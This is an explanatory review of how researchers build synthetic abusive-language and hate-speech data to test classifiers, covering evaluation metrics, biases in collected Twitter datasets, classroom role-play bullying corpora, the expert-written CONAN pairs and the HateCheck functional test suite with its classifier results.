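# Synthetic abusive-language data for testing classifiers: realism, coverage and label-flipping edits

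## What synthetic abusive-language data is and why people create it

Synthetic abusive-language data is abusive text that a person writes, or a language model generates, for a research dataset. Authentic data consists of messages that people wrote for their own purposes and researchers later collected. Abusive language includes hate speech, harassment, bullying and other attacks in text. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

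Researchers use synthetic data mainly to test the software that detects abuse, and sometimes to train it. They use it even though real abuse is easy enough to find online, because of how detection software gets its scores and what tends to go wrong when researchers gather real posts.

### How a classifier gets its score

An abuse classifier is a program that labels messages, for example as "abusive" or "not abusive". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off the operator has chosen. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of labelled messages, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. A large language model can also classify messages from a written instruction alone.

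Several annotators label each message, and the makers of the dataset combine their judgments into one gold label, which counts as correct. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority vote, 27 brought in extra annotators and eight settled disputes in meetings. Nine discarded the messages on which annotators disagreed, which probably makes the test easier, since those are often the hard cases.

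To score a classifier, developers hold back some of the labelled messages during training and then compare its output on them with the gold labels. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two, and stays low if either is low:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all abusive messages

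F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowering the cut-off catches more abuse, which raises recall, but it usually also flags more harmless messages, which lowers precision. Some researchers therefore plot precision against recall at every cut-off and report the area under the curve, which they call average precision.

These numbers depend heavily on how much of the test data is abusive. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, give the example of a dataset that is 70% hate speech. A program that labels every message as hate gets 70% precision and 100% recall on it, which gives an F1 of 82%. That score would look respectable in a results table.

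Annotators need a score as well, because they disagree a good deal about abuse and a plain percentage hides how much. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 messages, each marks 20 as abusive, and only five of those are the same. They still agree on 970 of the 1,000, since both passed over nearly everything. Two people flagging 20 messages each at random would agree on about 961. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got beyond that chance level, as a share of how far they could have got:

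kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can also handle missing labels and ratings on a scale.

Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely in practice. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. When they marked scams, which are rare, they agreed on more than 97% of tweets, yet average kappa across the eight languages was only 0.25. For the main choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues,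 2024) used a smaller set of tweets from the same day. Its annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until alpha reached 0.7, and all three later agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, a figure that is high partly because most tweets are plainly harmless.

A gold label depends partly on how disagreements between annotators are settled, so a classifier can lose marks for giving the same answer as an annotator whom the other two outvoted.

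### What is wrong with collected data

Little of what people post is abusive. A team that sampled at random would pay annotators to read hundreds of harmless messages for every abusive one, so most teams search for abuse instead. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 of the 135 datasets came at least partly from keyword searches. Other teams collected posts by particular users or replies to particular pages.

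The resulting datasets contain a much higher share of abuse than ordinary online messages do. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 publicly available training datasets released between 2016 and 2020 and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive. They put the real prevalence of abuse, meaning its share of all messages, at likely under 1%, depending on the community. Vidgen and Helen Margetts had told a House of Lords committee, in written evidence from the Alan Turing Institute, that prevalence was typically under 0.1% in measurement studies but 5% to 8% in some niche online spaces.

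Later counts are consistent with this. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful in *HateDay* and 0.29% in the 2026 study, where the rate ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Much of the difference between the two averages is probably due to how each study defined hate. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, whereas the 2026 study followed Twitter's policy on protected groups.

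The 36.7% average is not quite comparable with the Twitter figures, though. Vidgen and Derczynski counted everything that annotators had not marked as harmless, including profanity, while both Twitter studies counted only hate speech. Offensive tweets in *HateDay* outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 to 1 (French) and 19 to 1 (Portuguese), so including them would raise the real-world figure to a few per cent. The review's average also includes three synthetic datasets that consist entirely of abuse. Without them, the average is about 34%, which is still around ten times the broader real-world figure.

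A gap that large changes what a score means. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of abusive messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. In a set of 1,000 messages of which 367 are abusive, it would correctly flag about 330 and wrongly flag about 32, for a precision of 91%. If only ten of the 1,000 were abusive, the same classifier would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50, for a precision of 15%.

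Most of the text also comes from Twitter, which supplied 39 of the 63 datasets in the 2020 review, while Reddit and YouTube appeared in one each. Researchers relied on Twitter mostly because it long gave them easy access to its posts. Its share has since fallen only a little. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, found Twitter data in 55% of 492 datasets, and Wang and colleagues found it in 70 of their 135. Tweets are short, the people who write them are not typical of the population, and moderators may have removed some of the most overt abuse before researchers collect them. A classifier that does well on tweets may do worse on long forum posts or private chats.

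Data can also reflect the quirks of the search used to collect it. The best-documented case is a dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released in 2016, which became the most widely used in the field. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found in *Detection of Abusive Language* that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore score well on this dataset by learning to recognize how three accounts write.

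A classifier could also score well by recognising a topic. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive messages. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset cut F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%, and precision and recall fell by similar amounts. On five other abuse datasets, the trained classifier's F1 was between 53% and 62%.

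This mistake is hard to notice because the held-back test messages come from the same collection as the training messages. If football predicts abuse in the training messages, it also does so in the test messages, and a classifier that relies on it scores better. Testing on somebody else's dataset helps, as Wiegand and colleagues recommend, but that dataset will have its own quirks, and for some kinds of abuse there is no second dataset.

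### The case for writing it instead

People who write the messages themselves can avoid some of these problems. They can match every abusive remark about football with a harmless one, cover groups that keyword searches miss, and record who wrote what. In the 2020 review, only the four synthetic datasets fully described the people who wrote the content.

Four of the 63 datasets (6%) were synthetic. Three of them came from one publication, in which specialists in countering hate wrote hateful posts, and the fourth came from children playing roles in a classroom bullying scenario. The share seems to have changed little since then. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had made ten of 135 datasets (7%) in-house, either by hand or synthetically.

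Vidgen and Derczynski argue for synthetic data mainly in one short paragraph, and return to it briefly when they discuss how researchers can share datasets. The main paragraph appears, a little oddly, in a list of ways to annotate data. The placement makes some sense because a person who writes an abusive message for a dataset also supplies its label, although other readers may disagree with that label.

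They call such data "inherently non-authentic" and therefore not necessarily representative of real-world abuse. But they think it can mimic real behaviour if experts or relevant groups create it in realistic conditions. It may cover more types of abuse than collected data. Researchers can also alter a message slightly, sometimes just enough to flip its label, to find where a classifier fails. Synthetic data is usually easier to share, chiefly because no platform's terms of service apply, though they would still keep it away from potential extremists.

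These claims are reasonable, but the review does not test any of them. It cites one paper on label-flipping edits, and its only other evidence is four datasets from two publications. Most of the evidence has come since then, from datasets that other teams built.

The claim that synthetic data mimics real behaviour depends on having both the right writers and a realistic setting, and a dataset can easily have one without the other. An expert working alone may know what abuse looks like but still write it differently from someone who is angry or has an audience.

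Synthetic data can resemble real data in different ways: a single message can read like a real one, an exchange can unfold as real exchanges do, or a whole dataset can contain the various types of abuse in their real proportions. Broad coverage conflicts with the last kind of realism. For example, a dataset with 50 attacks on each of ten groups gives a rarely attacked group the same weight as a frequently attacked one. That is a defect for some purposes, but it is the reason to build such a dataset when the aim is to test whether a classifier protects the rarely attacked group at all.

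In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) define synthetic data as fabricated data that humans or machines create to imitate a genuine dataset, but they focus on the machine-made kind. They see close imitation as one of three aims, along with variety and privacy, and think that data far from realistic can still be useful for testing a system. They also hope that synthetic data will spare people exposure to harmful material. Handmade data doesn't offer this benefit, since somebody has to write it.

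### The main kinds of synthetic text

Synthetic text can come about in quite different ways, and the differences affect what a test built on it can show.

In role-play, participants take roles such as bully and victim and write to one another. This produces a conversation with replies and escalation, which is hard to get any other way. How natural the conversation is depends on how well the participants adapt to their roles.

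Experts usually write single messages. They study abuse, work against it or belong to groups that receive it, and they draw on what they have seen. They can focus on a particular target or form of attack, but a small group of writers will use a limited range of phrases, much as the three prolific Twitter accounts did.

A template is a sentence with a slot in it, such as "I hate [group]". Twenty templates and ten group names give 200 test cases in an afternoon. If a classifier flags the sentence for one group but not for another, the group name must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. But the text is stiff and repetitive, and few people would post it.

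Researchers can also edit existing text, whether real or invented. For example, changing "[Group] are ruining this town" to "Potholes are ruining this town" makes an abusive sentence harmless. Two texts that differ by a small edit and have opposite gold labels form a contrast pair. If the football tweets had come in contrast pairs, the word "football" would not have helped a classifier tell abusive tweets from harmless ones.

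In adversarial writing, people submit messages to a live classifier, check the label each one gets, and keep trying until a label is wrong. Developers then retrain the classifier on the messages it mislabeled, and the writers start again. This process finds weaknesses nobody anticipated, but they are specific to one classifier at one time.

Finally, a language model can generate the text. Vidgen and Derczynski judged in 2020 that synthetic data was not a scalable solution for the whole field. Model generation challenges that judgement because it makes large amounts of text easy to produce, but it also introduces a different bias. The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes research in which the output reflected each model's safety limits, including a tendency to avoid producing certain kinds of harm.

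*PersonaHate* (2026) generates hate speech with a language model, trains classifiers on it and tests them on outside datasets. It does not present this data as a replacement for human-authored benchmarks, which it describes as capturing naturally occurring discourse and the norms of particular platforms. That is a good argument for using collected posts but a weaker one for human-authored text in general, because an insult invented by an expert is human-authored but not naturally occurring.

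In practice, teams combine these methods. A team may edit posts it collected or have a language model fill in templates, so readers can't tell from the label "synthetic" who wrote a dataset's text or whether it is based on real messages.

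## Choosing who writes the abuse and under what conditions

The choice of writers and the situation they write in largely determines how realistic synthetic text can be. Individual messages can be realistic even when the interaction is not, since in a real conflict someone starts, others join in or object, the target answers, and the tone changes along the way. The mix of harmless talk and different types of abuse is a third aspect of realism.

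Readers can judge a message on its own and an interaction from the whole conversation, but they can't judge the mix of messages in a dataset by reading it, because a message doesn't show how common it is. Checking the mix requires counting abuse in authentic data, as Tonneau and colleagues did on Twitter, and such data is usually unavailable for private chats.

People who write alone, such as experts or trained annotators trying to fool a classifier, can produce convincing messages but have nobody to react to. Role-play can produce realistic interaction because the writers respond to each other. Filled-in templates rarely produce convincing messages or realistic interaction. A language model can write whole conversations, though they are not always believable. No method produces a realistic mix of abuse by itself, but a team can get one by setting quotas that match a count of real abuse.

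The interaction matters because a message from a quarrel is often hard to interpret on its own. "Sure, great joke" could be praise, mockery or a victim's attempt to shrug something off. For *BullyBench*, Verma, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) asked young adults to label bullying conversations written by teenagers. Annotators who saw the two preceding messages reached an alpha of 0.67 on the type of aggression, and those who saw five reached 0.79. Alpha was below 0.2 in a pilot without context, but the pilot also used different annotators and gave them fewer examples.

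### Italian pupils act out bullying on WhatsApp

Much bullying among teenagers happens in private group chats, which researchers cannot collect afterwards. Sprugnoli, Menini and colleagues therefore asked pupils to act out bullying for *Creating a WhatsApp Dataset to Study Pre-teen Cyberbullying* (2018). Vidgen and Derczynski counted this classroom dataset among the four synthetic ones in their review.

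Seventy pupils aged 12 and 13 took part, from three classes at two schools in Trento. They role-played in WhatsApp groups of about ten, mostly on their own phones and only after school. A researcher always played the victim. In each group two pupils played bullies, three or four helped them, and three or four defended the victim. Teachers assigned the pupils' roles, and the pupils swapped after three days.

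Each game began with a scenario that the pupils had discussed and agreed to. In one, a shy boy invites the class to his ballet show. In others, a pupil reports classmates who brought cigarettes to school, a mother persuades the teachers to set everyone more homework, or a clumsy dance video turns up online. Pupils could swear as long as they did not overdo it. They had to keep to their roles, insult only the victim, and leave the chat if they felt offended.

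Verma and colleagues counted 2,192 messages in the ten conversations the games produced. Two linguists marked 1,203 expressions that played a part in the bullying, including defences of the victim, and these made up 41% of the text. The bullies' helpers wrote 30% of the marked expressions, the bullies 29%, the defenders 28% and the victim 14%.

The pupils did some things that were in neither the scenarios nor the rules. Defenders pleaded for the victim, but 37% of their marked expressions were insults or threats, even though pupils were supposed to insult only the researcher. The bullies and their helpers also all encouraged one another, so Sprugnoli and colleagues had to change a label that had assumed helpers encourage the bully and not the reverse. One person writing all the parts could easily have missed both behaviours.

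The mix of abuse, however, followed the scenarios closely. The ballet show drew sexist remarks and the dance video drew remarks about weight. Nobody wrote sexual harassment or attacked the victim's race, nationality or religion. The linguists never used their label for joking insults, although teenagers often insult their friends for fun. These chats therefore can't be used to test whether a classifier can tell banter from bullying.

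Sprugnoli and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chats resemble real bullying, because there is no authentic WhatsApp bullying to compare them with. They looked instead for signs of realism in how the chats were produced. Pupils told them that the games were like a normal heated conversation on WhatsApp, with short violent outbursts over a single issue. Some had forgotten messages they had sent, as if they had got carried away. The pupils did not seem worried that adults were watching, and the researchers had to remind several of them of the rules.

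This is fairly weak evidence. Pupils who enjoyed a game may be generous about how realistic it was, and people forget messages they didn't care about. The reminders are perhaps the best sign, since pupils who were censoring themselves would not have needed them. Even so, the pupils were judging the realism of a short row about one issue. Strictly defined, cyberbullying is repeated aggression against someone who cannot easily defend themselves, which is different from insulting an adult researcher for a few days. The same researcher wrote all the victim's lines, so the chats don't show how a 12-year-old responds to this treatment.

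### Specialists write hate speech for CONAN

The racist and religious abuse that the Italian pupils never wrote is easier to get from people who deal with it at work. For *CONAN* (2019), Chung and colleagues used writers who worked for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that respond to hate online. There were over 100 of them, according to the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026). *CONAN* pairs hateful messages about Muslims with replies that argue against them, and its three language versions are the other three synthetic datasets in the 2020 review.

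Experts produced 4,078 pairs in English, French and Italian. Non-experts then paraphrased and translated these, bringing the total to 15,024, so nearly three quarters of the pairs are reworked versions of the others.

In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) closely replicated the method with 20 specialists from two NGOs. With an NGO expert's help, they first compiled a list of "prototypical" hateful texts about nine groups. The specialists wrote replies to texts from the list, then wrote their own pairs of hateful messages and replies. This produced 880 pairs in about a month.

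A prototypical text states a typical hateful claim plainly, which real users often avoid doing. Fanton and colleagues later took new hateful texts from a collection of social media posts in which annotators had written out what each post implied. They used the written implications instead of the posts, partly because the implications closely resembled their own prototypical texts. For example, a real post might be a sly joke about house prices since [group] moved in, while the implication would be "[group] ruin neighbourhoods". A classifier could detect every plain statement of this kind and still miss the joke.

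The specialists probably know which claims are going around, so the content of such a dataset may well be realistic even where the wording isn't. The 2026 survey also describes CONAN's material as sourced from social media, so some of its hateful texts may be closer to real posts than the replication suggests. Plain claims suit CONAN's purpose, which is to help develop systems that suggest replies, but they are less suitable for testing detection. The data also contain hardly any interaction, only one message and one reply, sometimes written by the same person.

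### French pupils act out hate speech

In *CyberAgressionAdo-v1*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2022) adapted the Italian role-playing game to include hate speech. The players were 142 volunteers aged 16 to 18 at three French high schools, and the scenarios covered ethnic origin, religion, homophobia and obesity. The scenarios drew on interviews and case studies from earlier research in French schools. In one, a girl jealous of a classmate shares a photo of the classmate holding hands with another girl, and two friends help her exclude the pair from their group.

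Five to seven people played each 45-minute game on classroom computers, using their characters' names. Pupils usually got their roles at random. The one new role was a friend of both sides who tries to make peace. Researchers outside the room again played the victims, while another researcher read along to check that everyone kept to the rules.

The new scenarios prompted abuse that was missing from the Italian chats. Across the 19 conversations, 37% of messages contained verbal abuse and 7.5% contained hate speech. Hate speech appeared in about 12% of messages in the games on homophobia and 11% in those on ethnic origin, but under 3% in those on obesity. The French pupils were also about four years older, but the Italians probably wrote no racist abuse mainly because no scenario called for it. The researchers also influenced the mix of abuse by running extra games on obesity and ethnic origin,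 because earlier research suggested that these kinds of victimisation had grown most.

In *CyberAgressionAdo-v2* (2024), Ollagnier relabelled the same conversations by what each message was meant to do, such as attack, defend or calm things down. Intentions were hard to label, and agreement between two annotators rose from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.79 only after the guidelines were revised.

The collection has since roughly doubled. *CyberAgressionAdo-Large* (Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 conversations with 5,789 messages, from about 243 participants at four high schools and a middle school. Roughly a third of the bullies' messages were open attacks on the victim. About 17% of the defenders' messages were open counter-attacks on the bully, and nearly as many were open counter-attacks on the bully's helpers. Every scenario had the same exchanges, such as a bully attacking the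 victim and a defender then attacking the bully.

These patterns owe a lot to the study's design, so Ollagnier and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding them as reliable insights into bullying. The pupils playing bullies attacked because their role required it, and the guidelines allow the label "attack" only for the bully's side and "defend" only for the victim's side and the peacemaker. The neutral messages are more informative because no role required them. They made up between a fifth and a third of each role's messages, including the bullies'. A classifier that monitors a chat must avoid flagging such messages even in the middle of a fight, and a collection of separate hateful posts cannot test that.

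The French team faced the same question about realism as the Italian team. In 2022 Ollagnier and colleagues wrote that they could not certify that the interactions were realistic, but they gave three reasons for confidence: the scenarios came from real experiences, the pace of a group chat leaves little time for invention, and earlier research had found that role-play reflects authentic language better than interviews or questionnaires do.

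The research on interviews and questionnaires doesn't help much, because the comparison that matters is with real chats. The argument about pace is stronger. Conversations in the enlarged dataset average about 160 messages, so someone posted roughly every 17 seconds during a 45-minute game. The messages average six or seven words, and many have the spelling of hurried texting. This supports the realism of both the single messages and the back-and-forth. But 45 minutes is too short for repeated bullying, so in 2022 the researchers described what they had collected as cyber aggression, not cyberbullying.

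### Irish teenagers write as bystanders

Verma and colleagues object to role-play with children because it may distress pupils or make cruelty seem normal, and because hardly anyone had checked whether the results were realistic. For BullyBench, they still used young writers, but without live role-play.

Twelve Irish teenagers, six girls and six boys, came for five-day research internships between 2023 and 2025. Six of them came on their own and the others in two groups of three. Each one worked through the following steps individually:

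1. The teenager rated 15 bullying scenarios from earlier studies for how realistic, serious and worth reporting they were.
2. The teenager picked scenarios with high ratings and updated them, for example by moving them to TikTok or Discord.
3. For each chosen scenario, the teenager wrote at least three messages that made things worse and three that defended the victim.
4. On later days, the teenager saw what previous participants had written and either changed the order of the messages or confirmed it.

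The result is ten conversations of 21 to 72 messages each, 553 messages in total. They read like group chats, but none of them took place. Someone may have written a reply months after the message above it, or for a different place in the conversation.

Two academics, two content moderators and a 19-year-old then judged some of these conversations. They rated realism, relevance to the scenario, and flow (how easy a conversation was to follow). They also noted whether each conversation showed features of bullying such as conflict, repetition, and support for either side. For comparison, they rated real bullying threads from Instagram, English translations of conversations from the Italian and French role-plays, and conversations written by a language model.

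The figures that Verma and colleagues highlight are easy to misread. For example, the 0.87 they report for the realism of the translated role-plays measures how far the raters agreed with each other. It comes from a version of kappa that corrects for most ratings being the same, and raters who all chose "not realistic" would get a perfect score. The teenagers' conversations scored lower, at 0.78, although raters found them more realistic.

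The ratings themselves are in the appendix, as counts of how often pairs of raters agreed or disagreed on each answer. The totals fit three raters per conversation, which would give these numbers of individual ratings:

| Conversations | Very realistic | Somewhat realistic | Neither | Somewhat unrealistic or not realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram threads (authentic) | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
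| Irish teenagers | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Translated role-plays | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Language model | 2 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 24 |

Even the real Instagram threads got the top rating only 71% of the time, so the teenagers' 63% is a good result. The role-plays got it only 17% of the time, but they had been translated, which can easily make slang sound wrong. In another appendix table, which covers all five raters, 23 of the role-plays' 25 ratings are at least "somewhat realistic", though only two are "very realistic".

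All of this is based on about eight conversations by the teenagers, seven from Instagram, and fewer than seven role-plays. The academics who rated the conversations also co-authored the paper, so they were not entirely independent.

The same tallies suggest that the teenagers' conversations are tidier than real ones. Raters found the Instagram threads somewhat hard to follow in seven of 21 ratings, and never said this of the teenagers' conversations. They saw clear support for the victim or the bully in all 24 ratings of the teenagers' work, but in only nine of 21 for Instagram. The difference in support is unsurprising, since the teenagers were told to write messages for both sides. In real threads, people often talk past each other and nobody steps in, so a high score for flow or support is not a sign of realism and may even be a sign of its absence.

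The split of messages between roles is also unusual. Victims write 4.5% of the messages in BullyBench, compared with about 16% in the Italian role-plays and 20% in the French. Bystanders write 78%, compared with 56% and 48%. Verma and colleagues describe the shares as similar across the three datasets, but these figures from their own table are not very close. It is unclear which bystanders write more, because one table lists 34% for the bully's supporters and 44% for the victim's, while another reverses the two.

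The low share of victim messages probably reflects an ethical decision. The researchers had teenagers write only as bystanders, to avoid reviving bad memories or setting them against each other. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out authentic confrontation. The dataset still labels 97 messages as the bully's and 25 as the victim's, but these also come from teenagers writing as bystanders. With only 25 victim messages, each one a classifier misses lowers its recall for victims by four percentage points.

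The role-plays are not a reliable guide to the right share either. Researchers played the victims in both, so the 16% and 20% mostly reflect how much those researchers said.

### What writers know and what they have to guess

The clearest contribution from writers in an affected group is current language. The Irish teenagers wrote "unalived" for "died", replaced letters with symbols, and knew which apps and features people their age would use. Such knowledge dates quickly. The dance video in the Italian scenario was on Musical.ly, which has since become part of TikTok.

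People who have been targets of abuse can also add details that outsiders would miss, such as a remark that sounds harmless until someone has heard it fifty times. A dataset can benefit from their knowledge even if other people write the messages. The French scenarios, for example, drew on young people's accounts of their own bad experiences, but other pupils wrote the messages. The Irish team recruited teenagers who had witnessed online bullying, so it drew more on bystanders' knowledge than on victims'.

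None of this gives a writer the aggressor's perspective. Someone who has received abuse knows the words but has to guess what the sender wanted, and never sees the messages the sender decided not to send. In the role-plays, pupils took their motive, often jealousy, from the scenario and were given their roles by a teacher or at random. A pupil randomly assigned to play a bigot may fall back on stock phrases.

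The players also didn't risk losing a friend or getting suspended for what their characters wrote, and they couldn't gain status by humiliating a rival. The victim was an adult playing an invented pupil, so there was no shared past to exploit. Real bullies can bring up a parent's illness or an embarrassing moment from last year, sometimes in words that mean nothing to anyone outside the class. Role-play probably contains too little of this kind of abuse and too many general insults, which are easier for a classifier to detect.

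Aggressors might know these things, but recruiting them would be hard to justify, and they might not write honestly for a researcher anyway.

### Protecting the writers

Writing abuse can upset the writer, and in a classroom it can affect how pupils treat each other afterwards. Both role-play teams obtained parents' consent, kept children out of the victim's role and had adults watching. The Italian pupils first had a lesson on cyberbullying and labelled real online threads in pairs, so they had seen such material before writing any. Afterwards they reviewed the chats with the researchers and discussed which exchanges were worst. The French schools had psychologists available, and the team returned a couple of weeks later for a two-hour discussion.

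For BullyBench, the teenagers could skip any task that involved bullying and learn programming or spreadsheets instead, without penalty. A psychologist was on call. The adults who labelled and rated the conversations had training in handling upsetting material, and annotators received €13 an hour for the time they worked, even if they stopped early.

Adults who work with abusive text for months need limits as well. Fanton and colleagues employed three students for 18 weeks to correct hateful messages and replies that a language model had written. The researchers told the students to work no more than two or three hours a day and take regular breaks, and met them weekly to ask about any distress.

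Several of these protections make the data less realistic. Using a researcher as the victim protects children from harm but keeps a child's reactions out of the data. Having pupils write alone stops them from turning on each other but also rules out real exchanges. During the games, the Italian researchers sent private reminders to pupils who broke the rules but let borderline cases go, because stepping in too often would have spoiled the illusion. They also left out pupils who had no smartphone, because lending them one would have made the game less realistic.

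There is little evidence on how well the protections work. Ollagnier and colleagues noticed that some pupils were surprised by how aggressive the messages were, but that nobody left the classroom upset. This is reassuring about the day itself, but less so about whether a pupil might later get a reputation for having played the bully too well. Teachers would be more likely to notice that than visiting researchers.

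## Deciding what the test must cover

Role-players mostly write the abuse their scenario calls for, which is why the Italian chats contain no racism. A gap like that matters more in a test, because the test can't show that a classifier fails on cases it doesn't include. Test makers therefore often list the abilities a classifier should have, then write cases for each one.

The best-known list of this kind comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a set of short English texts for testing hate speech classifiers. The idea comes from software engineering, where a functional test checks one ability of a program by giving it inputs whose correct outputs are known.

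### From 59 abilities to 29

To find abilities worth testing, the team reviewed earlier research on types of hate and common classifier mistakes. They also interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that monitor online hate, support victims or represent targeted communities. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate themselves. Among other things, the researchers asked them what they had seen moderation systems get wrong.

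Three problems that interviewees described became tests. The most common complaint was that systems flag counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, when people quote a hateful post to criticise it. One interviewee said that some people phrase a threat as a general statement about what should happen to a group, or begin with "I think that", because this is legally safer. Another had seen platforms hide posts by LGBT people who used a slur for themselves.

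The research and interviews produced 59 abilities, of which Röttger and colleagues kept 29. They dropped any ability that they couldn't test with a single English text or for which they couldn't write cases with a clear gold label.

Of the 29 tests, 18 cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, swearing, hate phrased as a question and five kinds of odd spelling. The other 11 cover text that resembles hate speech but isn't, such as counter-speech, friendly remarks about a group, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The team wrote each non-hateful case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate [group]" to "I love [group]".

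HateCheck covers hate speech, not abusive language in general, so it labels some abuse non-hateful, including "You make me sick" and a remark calling artists parasites. It contains 127 of these cases, aimed at individuals or at groups such as professions. A classifier built to catch all abuse should flag them, but those flags would count as errors on HateCheck.

### Writing and checking the cases

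The team generated 3,495 of the original 3,901 cases from 460 templates. They wrote the other 406 individually, and many of those mention no group, such as a sentence in which someone swears about lost keys. The templates cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Most sentences appear once for each group so that users can compare a classifier's scores between groups.

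Templates also make the scores less certain than the number of cases suggests. Many of the hateful tests have 140 cases, made by repeating 20 sentences for each of seven groups. A classifier that misreads a sentence about one group will often misread it about the other six.

The lead author wrote most of the sentences in about three weeks, and two co-authors reviewed them. They average nine words. The team tried to vary the vocabulary and grammar, but one main writer can only vary them so much. (GPT-HateCheck later used a language model to get more variety.)

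Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five people reading each case. Their agreement was very high for this field, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. On 99.4% of the cases, at least four of the five agreed with the gold label. The team removed the 22 cases that fell short, along with every other case made from the same templates, so that no group would have fewer cases than the others. This left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not.

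According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 421 sentences in the final set appear for all seven groups with the same label. Only 96 of them are non-hateful, so comparisons between groups mostly measure how well a classifier catches attacks and provide less evidence of whether it wrongly flags innocent remarks.

The annotators could also mark a case as unrealistic. They marked 23 cases, and no case was marked by more than one annotator. This is weak evidence of realism, because the option was meant mainly for nonsense. People do post sentences like "I hate [group]", but that doesn't show that most hate speech looks like this. The mix of cases isn't realistic and wasn't meant to be. Hateful cases make up 69% of the total, and each group gets about the same coverage.

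### What the first classifiers got wrong

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapted for classification at the time. One was trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two classifiers were commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. All four are far behind current models, but their mistakes are still useful for learning how to read such a test. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier labelled correctly.

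| Test | Gold label | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred ("I hate [group]") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate with swearing | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Swearing without hate | non-hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
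| Negated praise ("[group] are not good people") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful cases | non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

The two rows on negation are the most instructive, because neither Perspective nor SiftNinja could tell hateful negations from harmless ones. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the negated praise, which was hateful, and 96.2% of the negated hate, which was harmless. SiftNinja flagged 2.9% and 3.8%. Perspective therefore scored very high on negated praise and very low on negated hate, while SiftNinja did the opposite.

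A score on hateful cases therefore means little without the score on the matching non-hateful ones. Across the whole set, SiftNinja flagged 9% of the hateful cases and 13% of the non-hateful ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a text was not hateful. The researchers counted even its mildest warning as a flag, so a strict cut-off does not explain this result.

Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. A classifier that flagged every HateCheck case as hateful would score 68.8%, higher than the two BERT classifiers, which scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

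Perspective caught every hateful case that contained swearing and wrongly flagged only 2% of the non-hateful ones, so it was not simply reacting to swear words. With slurs, however, it was mostly reacting to the word itself. Results also varied from slur to slur. The first BERT classifier got every case right for one reclaimed slur and none right for three others, though each slur had only 15 to 19 cases.

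Both BERT classifiers were also less accurate for some groups than for others. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the first was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for every other group. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for all seven. The two BERT classifiers had the same design but struggled with different groups, so the difference probably comes from the tweets they were trained on.

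### What a clear label costs

The two rules that cut 59 abilities to 29 both excluded things that matter in practice. One rule limited the test to single English texts, which ruled out images and anything that depends on a conversation, although annotators for BullyBench agreed more when they saw more of the preceding messages. *FBHM* (2026) has since extended functional tests to hateful memes. The other rule required clear labels, which ruled out humour, described by one interviewee as "a value judgment thing".

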